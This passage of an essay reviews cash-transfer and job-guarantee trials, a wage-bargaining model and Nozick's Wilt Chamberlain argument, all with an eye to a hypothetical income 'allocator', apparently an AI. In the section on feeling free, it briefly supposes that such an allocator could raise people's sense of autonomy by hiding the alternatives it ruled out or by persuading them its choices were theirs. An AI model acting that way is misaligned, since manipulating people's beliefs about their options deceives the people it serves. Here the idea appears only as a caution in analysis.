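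In companion papers, the same team studied health, money and politics. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental health, like life satisfaction, improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. Physical health did not improve. Alexander Bartik and colleagues found that people felt financially healthier for a while but did not build much wealth. Their assets grew by at most about $2,000 more than the comparison group's, and their debts by $1,000 to $2,000 more. David Broockman and colleagues found no effect on political views or participation, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that an allocator would free people to become active citizens and keep watch over the allocator itself.

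OpenResearch's own summary, *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024), claims that recipients had greater agency, and gives examples such as moving to a new neighbourhood. It also concedes that $1,000 a month cannot cure a chronic illness, supply missing childcare or make housing cheap. When Vivalt and colleagues asked about barriers to work, such as a lack of transport or childcare, they likewise found that the payments made no significant difference. Cash often fails to help when a person needs something that is not for sale at a price she can afford, as the cleaner's neighbour found with the buses.

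### Twelve hundred euros a month in Germany

In Germany, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which supports basic income, funded the payments through about 140,000 donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had after-tax incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. They compared 107 of the recipients with 1,580 people who received no monthly payment. They excluded the other 15 recipients, who had agreed to talk to journalists, in case the publicity affected their answers.

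*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job or how often they changed jobs. It found a shift towards part-time work that was small enough to be due to chance, and a small rise in the number of people in training or education.

The effects on well-being were much larger than in America. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports them in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how much people's answers normally vary. During the three years, mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, the sense of purpose in life by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.43. A March 2026 update added a survey from 18 months after the last payment. An index combining the three measures had risen by 0.38 during the trial and was still 0.36 higher at the time of that survey.

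Recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave 7 to 8 per cent of it to charity, friends and family. They spent more on travel and saw their friends for an extra 1.3 hours a week. There is some evidence that they also slept longer. These are ordinary uses of money, which makes it easier to believe that recipients did what they wanted rather than what a basic-income charity might have hoped to see.

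### How the German researchers measured autonomy

The team asked people how far they agreed with the sentence "I feel that I can freely determine my life", from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely), to find out whether they felt in charge of their lives. The team wrote this question themselves, and *Supplementary Material for "Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency"* (2025) explains how they used it. Recipients' answers were 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, a noticeable but limited improvement. If the answers followed a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 63 per cent of it.

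A single question is a limited measure of autonomy, and because the researchers did not ask it before the payments began, we cannot check whether recipients already felt freer than the comparison group. That seems unlikely, since recipients were, if anything, slightly less happy at the start. The researchers did ask everyone about stress beforehand, including whether they felt in control of the important things in their lives and of how they spent their time. Recipients' stress scores improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, which supports the autonomy result.

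At the end of the three years, the researchers also asked recipients to describe in their own words how the money had affected them. Financial security came up in 72 per cent of the answers, and 25 per cent mentioned greater freedom of choice. Eight per cent of recipients said that the payments had made no difference. The researchers report the effect on perceived autonomy only for the years when people were being paid, so we do not know whether it lasted after the payments ended, as the gains in mental health did.

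Miriam Witz, who led the project at the charity, told an interviewer that the effects were stronger for people who were more dependent on others, and that the ability to say "no" is very important. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, published her remarks. Her claim about dependence, if right, would strongly support the case for the allocator, but there were only 107 recipients, 51 of them women, so even a comparison between men and women is very uncertain.

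### Finland and Stockton

In an earlier trial, in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58, picked at random from those on basic unemployment benefits. This was about as much as they had been getting already, but they no longer had to look for work, and they kept the whole payment if they found some.

*Removing Welfare Traps* (Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen, 2022) found that the basic income made no clear difference to how many days people worked in the first year, although it made taking a job much more worthwhile financially. Most recipients kept using employment services even though they didn't have to. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for everyone else, so we cannot tell how much of the difference the basic income caused. Recipients also reported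 better well-being in a survey, though fewer than a third of them answered it.

The Finnish trial is useful because it distinguishes between freedom from an official's orders and the effect of having more money. Recipients had more negative liberty because they no longer had to satisfy anyone that they were looking for work, and they worked no less.

In Stockton, California, a privately funded programme paid 125 people $500 a month for two years from February 2019. In the first year, the share with full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 per cent among recipients and from 32 to 37 per cent in the comparison group. The extra seven points, which supporters emphasised, amount to about nine people. One recipient had been unable to finish a real-estate licence for more than a year because he could not afford the time off work. The payments let him finish it. The cleaner's problem with nursing college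 is similar, but one man's story does not show how common such cases were. Stacia West and Amy Castro, who evaluated the programme, found steadier incomes and better mental health in the first year, but the health gains faded in the second, during the pandemic.

### Why the results differ

The American and German trials both paid people of the same ages a similar sum for three years, yet they had quite different results.

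| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in the analysis | 1,000 | 107 |
| Average household at the start | 3 people | 1 person |
| In work at the start | 58 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Rise in household income | About 40 per cent | 46 to 110 per cent |
| Effect on employment | 4.1 points lower | None found |
| Well-being after the first year | Back to the comparison group's level | Still higher, even 18 months after the last payment |

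The difference in employment may be smaller than it looks. A fall of 4.1 points among 107 people is about four people. With about 93 per cent of them in work, chance alone could move the rate by nearly 5 points in either direction. The German researchers surveyed people repeatedly and checked official records, so their estimate is more precise than this rough calculation suggests. Even so, they might well have missed an effect as small as the American one.

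Chance cannot easily explain the difference in well-being. Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations, about a tenth of what the German team found. Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient controlled the whole payment, while an American typically shared $1,000 with two other people. This is plausible, but by the end of the German trial about a third of the participants lived with someone else, and the average gains had not shrunk. Comparing Americans who lived alone with those who did not would be a better test.

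The German team also suggests that Americans lost some of the benefit by working less, because jobs give people company and a routine, as Marie Jahoda argued. But the loss from being out of work would be far too small to cancel a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. Only 4.1 per cent of recipients were out of work because of the payments. Even if each of them lost a full standard deviation of well-being, which would be a very large loss, the average would fall by about 0.04 standard deviations.

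Poverty is a more promising explanation. American recipients were poorer and more often had children to support, and they lacked the health insurance and unemployment protection that most Germans have. If the money goes on a medical bill or a car repair, little is left for a holiday or savings. If this explanation is right, cash adds most to people's sense of freedom where the state already covers the basics, which would be a reason to combine it with free services.

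In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner emphasise how generous and predictable payments are. Generosity may well matter. Vivalt and colleagues list smaller American programmes, such as one that gave new mothers $333 a month, in which researchers found no effect on employment. Predictability cannot explain the difference between the German trial and the American trial of $1,000 a month, because both promised a fixed sum every month for three years. The pandemic may explain why the Americans felt better in the first year, when many people were losing work and the payments offered more protection than usual, but it does not explain why the Germans were still better off in 2025.

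### Whether working less is a use of freedom

Suppose the cleaner works 30 hours a week at $15 an hour, earning $450. A grant of $1,000 a month adds about $230 a week. She can keep her hours and have $680, or halve them and have about $455. She can still choose any combination of time and money she had before, as well as many new ones. An unconditional payment therefore increases her substantive freedom before she does anything with it, and no finding about her working hours could refute this. The trials can only measure which of the new options people took and how they felt about them.

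Vivalt and colleagues similarly say that such a programme would benefit people mainly by giving them more choice over their time and money, or by letting them buy more. They also conclude that recipients' choices showed how much they value time away from work. Vivalt told the University of Toronto that there was "no judgment of people spending more time on leisure". The university gives the example of a single mother of eight who had two jobs before the payments began. It would be strange to count it as a failure if she used the money to watch a film once a week.

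But the cleaner can halve her hours only if her employer lets her. Before the payments began, 44 per cent of the Americans with jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did. Most of the fall in working time came from people who had no job at all, rather than from people who cut their hours or gave up a second job. Some of them may have wanted just one free evening a week, but chosen not to work because employers offered them only all their shifts or none.

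Working less can also reduce a person's later options, if employers distrust a gap in her record or she loses touch with her trade. The American figures give some reason for concern. Pathways to Work, a US government review of research on employment programmes, rated the trial's design highly. It lists a fall in employment of 3.7 percentage points after a year and a half and 7 points after nearly three years, based on state records and a slightly earlier version of the analysis. Recipients looked harder for work as the payments neared their end. After the payments stopped, the difference in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was still fairly large. A longer follow-up is needed to show whether people who had stopped working were able to go back.

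Two other findings are harder to interpret. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to say that a disability or health problem limited the work they could do. They may have seen a doctor, or stopped forcing themselves to work while ill, and either would be a good use of the money. But if they were getting sicker, leaving work was less of a free choice. Their partners also worked less, and we do not know who made that decision. Critics of the decommodification index would point out that a woman who gives up her job because her husband now has a grant may have become more dependent on him.

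The Germans may have gained freedom even though they stayed in their jobs. The payment was close to the poverty line for a single person, so many of them could have quit and got by for a while, which put them in a different position from people who had to stay. Recipients changed jobs no more often than anyone else, but they became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the trial. The researchers did not establish why. Some recipients may have asked for better conditions, or a job may be easier to like when one could leave it.

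Some people value having a job more than having enough money to leave one. A recent programme guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed people in the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, the village where Jahoda studied unemployment. Kasy and Lehner report that nearly everyone who was offered a job took it, and that participants had more structure to their days, more company and a stronger sense of common purpose. A larger cash payment might not have given them the option they cared about most.

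### Feeling free and having options

The payments still gave the American recipients more money to spend in the third year, but by then they felt no better than the comparison group. They had probably got used to their extra freedom, but if we measured freedom by well-being, we would conclude that it had disappeared. Feelings are a poor guide to how many options a person has, which is also why Sen distrusted the cheerful answers of the Bengali widows.

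The same problem could arise in the other direction. An allocator could raise the cleaner's score on the German question to 9 out of 10 by giving her more to choose from, by hiding the alternatives it had ruled out, or by persuading her that its choices had been hers. The question worked reasonably well in Germany because we know independently that recipients had an extra €1,200 a month and could spend it on anything.

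Still, it matters whether people feel they direct their own lives. An option is of little use to a person who does not know about it or does not believe she can take it. On most accounts, positive liberty also depends partly on how she makes her decisions. The evidence is strongest where people had more options, used them and felt freer, as the German recipients did.

Their savings may also explain why the gains lasted. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients had formed better habits, and conclude that a temporary programme can bring lasting benefits. But recipients had also saved about €447 a month more than the comparison group, or roughly €16,000 over 36 months, which is more than a year's worth of payments. Anyone who still had that money 18 months later could afford to leave a bad job or take a course. The Americans saved almost nothing and had no lasting gains. Two trials cannot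 settle the matter, but their results are consistent with the view that people continued to feel better when they kept some of their new options.

### What a temporary payment can tell us about a permanent one

An allocator would guarantee the cleaner a living for life, whereas these payments stopped after two or three years. Someone who knows she will need a wage again in 2024 has good reason to keep her job in 2022, so people might work much less under a permanent guarantee. But temporary payments could also reduce work more than permanent ones, by encouraging people to take time off while they can afford it. Three years is about long enough to train as a nurse, but someone might not start if failing one exam would leave her without an income before she finished.

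The payments were also modest. In America, $12,000 a year was slightly below the poverty line for one person, and most recipients had a family. Few of them could have lived on it, so the trial shows how people use a partial income but can't show what they would do if they no longer needed an employer. The German recipients came closer to not needing one, but there were only 107 of them, and they were healthy young adults in steady work.

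Everyone in these trials lived in a market economy, so the results, like those from welfare states, are evidence about the cash version of the allocator but hardly any evidence about direct allocation. Recipients were also scattered among millions of people who still needed their wages. If the cleaner had received the cash and turned down the night shift, her supervisor could easily have found someone else to work it.

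## What guarantees did to bargaining power in whole communities

If every cleaner in a city received a guaranteed income, supervisors would find it harder to fill the night shift. They might have to pay more for it, or stop changing the hours at a day's notice. Studies that pay scattered individuals cannot detect this effect, because a firm with one recipient among its two hundred staff has no reason to change what it offers, and most low-wage firms pay everyone in a job the same rate. Vivalt and colleagues' finding that recipients' wages had not risen therefore applies to people with extra money in an ordinary labour market, and does not show how the market would change if everyone had the money.

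*Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) makes the same criticism of the income experiments of the 1970s, and adds that people watch their neighbours and that someone may find it easier to leave a job when others on the street have done so. Studies of programmes that cover a whole village, town or state can capture both effects. But no community has an exact match to compare it with, so if a large employer closes in the same year, researchers may mistake the consequences for an effect of the payments.

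### How an exit option changes a wage

A worker and a firm can agree on a wage only if both gain from the job. Let p be what the cleaner adds to the firm's weekly revenue, and let r be the lowest wage at which she would rather work than leave. The gap between them, p − r, is the surplus from her working there. If she gets a share β of it, her wage is

w = r + β(p − r).

Suppose her work is worth $750 a week to her employer and she gets a third of the surplus. Without the job she would earn $150 a week from odd jobs, and because she values her time, she would take the job only if it doubled her income. So r, the lowest wage she would accept, is $300, and her wage is 300 + 450/3 = $450.

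Now she gets a guaranteed $100 a week, whether or not she works. If she leaves, she has $250, so a job must bring her total to $500 to be worth taking. The guarantee covers $100 of that, so r is $400. Her wage rises to 400 + 350/3, or about $517. She gets the increase without leaving because the firm knows she could leave.

This result depends on her wanting the job to double her income. If she instead wanted a fixed $150 for her time, she would need $400 in total and would already have $100 of it, so r would stay at $300 and her wage would not change. She keeps an unconditional payment whether she stays or leaves, so it strengthens her position only if losing a wage hurts less when she has something else to live on. That is very plausible for someone who would otherwise miss the rent, and less so for someone with large savings. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy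 and Lehner think it unlikely that a basic income would lower wages, but they grant that theory alone does not settle the question.

A benefit that people receive only if they have a job has the opposite effect. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings in the United States, is an example. If the cleaner got $100 a week only if she worked, leaving would still give her just $150. She would accept a wage of $200, because the benefit would bring her total to $300. The formula then gives a wage of about $383, so she ends up $33 better off and the firm keeps the other $67. She also has more to lose by quarrelling with her supervisor, as Kasy and Lehner point out, because she would lose the benefit along with the job.

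The table adds a guaranteed public job that pays $400 and is no better or worse than her current one. It leaves out the taxes that would fund each policy.

| | Her weekly income if she leaves | Lowest wage she accepts | Wage | Her income in the private job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $150 | $300 | $450 | $450 |
| $100 whether or not she works | $250 | $400 | $517 | $617 |
| $100 only if she works | $150 | $200 | $383 | $483 |
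| A public job at $400 | $400 | $400 | $517 | $517 |

She has to work for the $400 too, but not for her present employer, so the public job gives her somewhere to go.

Jesse Rothstein (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a model of supply and demand. In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, he simulated the American earned income tax credit and a negative income tax, which pays most to people who earn nothing. On his preferred assumptions, an extra dollar spent on the credit raised recipients' incomes by 73 cents, because more people looked for work and wages fell. An extra dollar spent on the negative income tax raised them by $1.39. Testing these predictions requires places where the guarantee covered everyone.

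### A guaranteed income for a Canadian town

From 1975 to 1977, Canada's federal government and the province of Manitoba ran an experiment called Mincome. In most places it paid scattered families, but in Dauphin, a town of just under 9,000 people, every resident could join. A family of four with no other income received $19,500 a year in 2014 Canadian dollars, about 38 per cent of the median family income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned, so a family that earned $6,000 received $16,500 and had $22,500 in total. Payments stopped once earnings reached $39,000. About a fifth of the town took part at some point, and the rest could have joined if their incomes had dropped.

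Calnitsky and Latner measured the share of households with any wages before and during the experiment. In Dauphin, the share fell from 75.3 to 60.6 per cent. It fell from 78.0 to 66.4 per cent among scattered families elsewhere in rural Manitoba who received the same payments, and from 79.0 to 75.7 per cent among families who received nothing. The drop in Dauphin was 11.3 percentage points larger than among families who received nothing and 3.1 points larger than among the scattered recipients. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the 3.1-point difference to living in a community where everyone had the same guarantee.

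The 3.1-point difference is weak evidence because the comparison included only 45 scattered households, and chance could easily explain it. The larger figure is also uncertain because the Dauphin households had chosen to enrol, and people who expected to earn less had more reason to do so. Green (2021), in *Labour Supply Issues Related to a Basic Income and Income Assistance*, finds that most recent estimates point to modest responses, whereas women in the 1970s responded much more strongly to changes in wages and income. A similar programme might therefore reduce work less today.

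In a survey halfway through the experiment, 35 of the 322 people who explained why they had joined gave a reason that suggested less paid work. Twelve could not find a job, eight were ill, disabled or elderly, eight wanted to care for their families, and seven wanted to study. A 31-year-old woman wanted a year at home with her children and had two years of university left. The payments seem to have given these people a choice they wanted, or at least made a bad situation easier to bear.

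Early in Dauphin's guaranteed income scheme, in February 1975, the Chamber of Commerce invited one of its directors to answer questions and hear criticism. Some people expected a guaranteed income to subsidise low wages, as Polanyi thought Speenhamland had done. Others expected firms to raise wages because workers had an alternative. Calnitsky (2020), in *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income*, tested both views with an old survey of firms' wages, vacancies and job applications, and found support for the second. This is the most direct evidence from a rich country that a guarantee for a whole town can raise the wages firms offer. But it comes from one small town, where farming mattered more than in most cities and everyone knew the payments were temporary.

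### Kenyan villages

A much larger experiment is under way in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in a second group of villages got the same monthly amount for two years, those in a third group got about $500 at once, and those in a fourth got nothing. The average village had 118 eligible adults. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys from October 2019 to January 2020, when people in the three paid groups had received about the same total. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

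In the villages with the 12-year promise, people worked fewer hours for wages on farms. Their hours of self-employment outside farming rose slightly more than their farm wage hours fell, but their total working hours did not clearly change. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 per cent, mostly through new shops, and their profits nearly doubled before subtracting the value of the family's own labour. Wages in farming and construction rose. The lowest wage for which people said they would join a public works project, which corresponds to r in the bargaining model, also rose.

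This fits the idea that people with an exit option can hold out for more. But the payments equalled about 15 per cent of spending in similar villages, so customers also had more money, which alone could have made employers compete for workers. The results do not separate the two explanations. The number of wage jobs in the villages did not fall, and Banerjee and colleagues infer that workers from outside took the jobs villagers gave up. If a city guaranteed its cleaners an income and a neighbouring city did not, firms could likewise bring in cleaners from the neighbouring city instead of raising pay.

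People also moved from wage work to self-employment in the villages that got two-year payments and in those that got lump sums. The lump sums raised business revenues at least as much as the 12-year promise did. This suggests that the main obstacle to leaving wage work, for poor farm workers, was the cost of stocking a shop, which a lump sum or shorter payments can also cover. But mental health improved less with the lump sum, perhaps because people had risked the money on a business and had no more payments coming.

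### Alaska and Madhya Pradesh

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people working, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment held up better in industries that sell to local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell elsewhere. This suggests that people's extra spending created enough jobs to make up for any who stopped working.

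Alaska offers the best evidence on a permanent payment to everyone. That evidence gives little support either to fears that people would stop working or to hopes that they would gain bargaining power. Nobody can live on $1,500 a year, so the dividend would barely change what the cleaner could refuse.

A small payment can matter more to someone whose debts tie her to an employer. In 2011 and 2012, researchers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tested monthly payments in eight villages, compared them with twelve others, and ran a separate pilot in a tribal village. Adults at first received 200 rupees a month (about $4 at the time), and children half as much. *Basic Income* (2015), by Sarath Davala, Renana Jhabvala, Soumya Kapoor Mehta and Guy Standing, describes labourers who had borrowed from landowners and had to work for them until they repaid the loan. According to the book, some families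 used the payments to clear such debts or avoid new ones, and many people moved from casual labour to farming their own land.

If this is right, a few dollars a month gave some people back the freedom to leave an employer, which is a bigger change than a higher wage. But the evidence on bondage rests mainly on interviews and family histories, and it doesn't show how many people would have got free without the payments. The evaluators were also closely involved in the pilots. Jhabvala is a leader of SEWA, the women's union that ran them, and Standing is one of the best-known campaigners for basic income. The accounts are good evidence that payments can free people from bondage, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens.

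### Guaranteed work in India and Austria

The evidence on private wages is stronger for India's rural employment guarantee, which began in 2006. It promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year, mostly manual work on projects such as roads and ponds. In *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, Clément Imbert and John Papp (2015) compared districts that got the scheme early with those that got it later, and found that private wages for casual labour rose by about 5 per cent. They calculated that poor people gained a great deal from this rise, including those who never worked for the scheme.

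In Andhra Pradesh, the state later introduced a more reliable way to pay workers on the scheme, and researchers randomised the order in which areas received it. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2023) found that earnings rose by 14 per cent in households that the scheme served. Other work accounted for 86 per cent of that gain, because private employers paid more and hired more. Workers also held out for higher wages than before.

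Employers hired more people even though labour cost more, and employment grew most in villages where a few people owned much of the land. A landowner with that much monopsony power keeps wages low partly by hiring fewer people. Once workers can get a decent wage from the state, he has to pay that wage however many people he hires, so he no longer gains by hiring fewer. Imbert and Papp found that the scheme drew people away from private work, so the effect on private jobs is less certain than the effect on wages.

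Farmers have long complained that the guarantee makes labourers scarce and expensive. In December 2025, India's parliament passed a law to replace the scheme. It raises the guarantee to 125 days a year but lets states suspend the work for up to 60 days around sowing and harvest, when farms most need labour and an exit option would be worth most to a labourer.

The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, had a different purpose. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme, MAGMA, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first had to attend about eight weeks of training. They could then refuse the job and keep their unemployment benefit, but none turned it down. Most of the jobs were in a new social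 enterprise, where people restored furniture, looked after gardens or helped elderly neighbours. Private firms received a subsidy to create others. Each job paid at least the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for that occupation, and participants could work part-time if they needed to.

Kasy and Lehner randomly assigned half of the first 62 participants to start four months before the rest. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, it scored 0.68 on a 0-to-1 scale of Jahoda's benefits of work, including income, while the waiting group scored 0.57. The largest gain was in fewer money worries, followed by feeling recognised by other people. Gains in daily structure, company and shared purpose were smaller, and any one of them could be due to chance, since only about 20 people in each group answered the survey. Over the whole programme, participants were employed for an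 average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in nearby towns. Most of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, but participants also spent 29 more days in unsubsidised ones.

The guarantee does not seem to have displaced other workers, since short-term unemployment in the area did not rise. People who would soon qualify for a guaranteed job also found work faster than people in the comparison towns, so the prospect of one does not seem to have stopped them looking. The 2026 version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* puts the cost at €237 per participant per month and the gain in participants' income at €102. On those figures, the guarantee was an expensive way to raise incomes, so the case for it has to rest largely on what else participants gained from working. The study cannot show whether private employers raised wages in response, because collective agreements largely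 fix wages in Austria.

### What a guaranteed job adds to cash

A guaranteed job can set a standard for conditions as well as pay. If the city offered cleaning work in the daytime with a month's notice of any change, a private firm that wanted the cleaner at night would have to compensate her for the difference. A cash grant lets her refuse the night shift but does not provide a job with better hours.

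A guaranteed job also helps people no employer will hire. A higher r doesn't help them because they have no wage to bargain over. In Gramatneusiedl, the programme adapted jobs to people's health and family duties and gave them a place where others expected them and valued their work. The German trial gave recipients money and a stronger sense of running their own lives, but nearly all of them already had jobs. The two programmes suited different people, which is why Kasy and Lehner want to combine them.

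A job guarantee on its own still leaves people dependent on work. The cleaner could leave her supervisor, but she would get a public one, and if he treated her badly, she could only go to another private firm. She also couldn't spend three years at nursing college, because the job that paid her would take up her days. MAGMA's participants were in a better position because the programme offered them a job but let them keep their benefits if they refused it.

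### When employers stop needing workers

In the bargaining model, a better exit option raises the cleaner's wage only while p, the most the firm will pay, is greater than r, the least she will accept. Suppose a robot could clean the same offices just as well for $600 a week. The firm would then pay her no more than $600, however much her work is worth, so p falls to $600. With the $100 guarantee, her wage drops from $517 to about $467. If the robot's price falls to $350, no wage suits both sides, because she wants at least $400. Without the guarantee, she would have kept the job at about $317, but she would have been competing with a robot that got cheaper every year.

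The guarantee spares her that, which is a real gain in freedom. But she would have no wage for a higher guarantee to improve. The state could still offer her a public job, but private firms would not need to match its pay if machines did the work better. She would keep some bargaining power where people wanted a human being, such as a patient who preferred her to a machine at the bedside. Otherwise, the allocator would decide her income.

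## The libertarian objection that guaranteed shares require constant interference

Suppose an allocator decides everyone's income and gets every share right. People would then buy, swap and give things away, and the shares would soon change. Nozick (1974), in the "Distributive Justice" chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argues that nobody could keep the original shares in place without repeatedly interfering in people's lives. If he is right, an allocator that promised everyone a particular share would have to keep restricting what people did with it.

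### Patterns and how people upset them

Nozick thinks a person is entitled to what she has if she fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it as a gift or in a sale from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers how to put things right after theft or fraud. He calls such principles historical because they depend on how people came to have what they have, whereas end-result principles depend only on how much each person has. If one woman has ten acres and her neighbour has five, it would be equally just under an end-result principle for them to change places. Nozick objects that we would first want to know whether either of them had worked for the land or stolen it.

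A principle is patterned if it makes people's shares vary with some characteristic, such as need, merit or effort. Some patterned principles are also historical, such as those based on merit, which depends on what people have done. Marx's "to each according to his needs" is patterned, and so is any formula an allocator might use to set everyone's share. Nozick's own theory is not patterned. Some people earn wages while others win bets, receive gifts or live on a partner's income, and no single characteristic explains who ends up with what.

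To argue against patterns, he lets his opponent choose the distribution she thinks is just and calls it D1. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. The fans happily drop the money into a box with his name on it. A million people come in one season, so he receives $250,000 and is richer than anyone else.

Nozick calls the new distribution D2. He argues that if the fans were entitled to their money under D1, they were entitled to give it to Chamberlain. Everyone who stayed at home still has their share from D1, so he thinks they have nothing to complain about. He concludes that D2 is just, although it no longer fits the pattern.

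Nozick concludes that keeping to a pattern requires continuous interference. Someone must either stop people from transferring things as they wish or keep taking from some people what others have chosen to give them. The state could let fans pay to watch Chamberlain and tax him afterwards, but Nozick would count the tax as interference too.

He considers whether people might maintain the pattern voluntarily. Everyone would have to want to maintain it, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with millions of strangers. An AI allocator could help with the last two. It could warn the cleaner that a gift of $40 would push her sister above her proper share. But it would have to monitor everyone's dealings to do this, and it would still need some way to handle people who ignored its warnings.

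### Whether the fans owned their money outright

The guide to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) takes the example to show that patterned theories are inconsistent, because their defenders tell people that their shares are rightfully theirs, then object when people use them. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already answered this in *Libertarianism without Foundations*, his 1975 review of Nozick's book. He argued that someone who favours a fairly equal distribution can give people property subject to taxes rather than absolute ownership, and that those taxes can preserve the features of the distribution she cares about. The fans may still spend their money on basketball, and Chamberlain signs his contract knowing that he will have to pay tax.

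Nagel's reply removes the inconsistency, but the terms of ownership still need a defence. An allocator could hand out coats on condition that nobody lent one to a friend, then say that people had never owned the coats outright. That would be consistent, but the coats would give people much less freedom. So the reply protects a pattern from Nozick's objection only if the terms of ownership leave people enough control over what they have.

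Nagel also complained that Nozick had arbitrarily postulated such strong property rights, according to a column from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation. But Nagel thinks some rights are strong. Another column from the institute quotes him as saying that he would rather face a much higher risk of murder than lose his right not to be murdered. Libertarians give property rights the same inviolable status, whereas Nagel thinks a decent society must let people own property but may limit what ownership includes. He seems right that the two cases differ, since most of us would be horrified to lose the right not to be murdered, but few people feel that way about a change in the tax rate.

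### Third parties and the fans' other wishes

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977), G. A. Cohen denied that the transfer in Nozick's example leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Philosophy et cetera's *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) quotes his argument that a person's "effective share" depends on what she can do with what she has, and so partly on what other people have. If Chamberlain bids for a flat that the cleaner wants, her savings buy less, even though she never went to a game. A large enough fortune also gives its owner power over other people, including people not yet born when the fans bought their tickets.

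Nozick cannot dismiss this kind of complaint entirely. As Philosophy et cetera points out, he accepts that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, and that a person who owns the only desert water hole that has not dried up may not charge whatever he likes. He and Cohen therefore disagree about how much harm to third parties justifies interference. Chamberlain's $250,000 would have bought several houses in 1974, but it would have given him little control over anyone else's life. Cohen's argument gives a better reason to limit very large fortunes than to prevent every departure from equality, and it would be much stronger against someone who owned most of a country's machines.

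Cohen's other reply is that a fan who gladly pays 25 cents to watch Chamberlain may still not want him to have a quarter of a million dollars. She might prefer a society without large fortunes, but staying home would make no difference to his. If enough fans agree with her, they can vote for a tax on high incomes and then buy their tickets with a clear conscience, without having to work out how their own spending affects the distribution.

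This is a good answer to Nozick's doubts about information and coordination, but it does not address the objections of Chamberlain or the fan who voted against the tax. Nozick would say that a majority has no more right to take Chamberlain's money than a single fan has. And if nobody had elected an AI allocator or could change its rules, this answer could not justify its limits, even if it accurately forecast how people would vote.

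### A floor is easier to keep than a pattern

The Chamberlain example is much less of a problem for someone who wants only to guarantee a minimum. According to course notes from Pomona College, a very strict egalitarianism would forbid the payments, but most patterns would not obviously forbid them. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly describe principles that call for redistribution only under certain conditions, which Chamberlain's season probably would not meet. The philosopher David Schmidtz thinks Nozick found a serious problem with principles that judge a distribution by a snapshot of who has what, but he adds that not all patterned principles do this.

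Suppose each fan starts the season with $10,000 and the state guarantees everyone $8,000. A fan who goes to one game ends up with $9,999.75. Chamberlain is rich, but nobody has fallen below the minimum, so the guarantee gives the state no reason to intervene. Now suppose illness leaves ten people with nothing. Bringing them back up to $8,000 costs $80,000. The state could take it all from Chamberlain, who would keep $170,000 of his season's income, or collect 8 cents from each of a million people. Either way, it does not need to forbid anyone to buy a ticket.

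Nozick would still object to the tax. He claims that taxing what people earn by working is "on a par with forced labor". If the cleaner earns $450 for a 30-hour week and pays a tenth in tax, he would compare this to making her work three hours for someone else. He grants that a tax leaves her more choice than an order to do a particular job, but he asks us to imagine a series of forced-labour schemes. The first requires one task, the next offers a choice between two, and so on. He suggests that adding choices does not stop the schemes from being forced labour.

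Nozick also compares a man who wants to see a film with one who is happy to watch the sunset. The first has to earn the price of a ticket, so he pays tax to help the needy, while the second earns nothing extra and pays nothing. Nozick asks why the state may take some of the first man's wages for the needy if it would be wrong to make the second man give up some of his leisure for them.

One answer is that conscription takes away more control than taxation does. An official who conscripts a man to work decides where he will be and what he will do with his body for several hours, while a man who is taxed chooses his own job and can change it or work less. This difference seems important even if the work and the tax are worth the same amount, though it shrinks as the tax rises.

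Many people face bad options, Nozick says, but the tax counts as forcing because others impose the taxpayer's options by threatening force in violation of her rights. This assumes that taxation violates her rights, which is what the two sides disagree about. His definition of freedom was circular in the same way. He has a better case against very high taxes on wages than against all taxation.

### The objection and the three versions of the allocator

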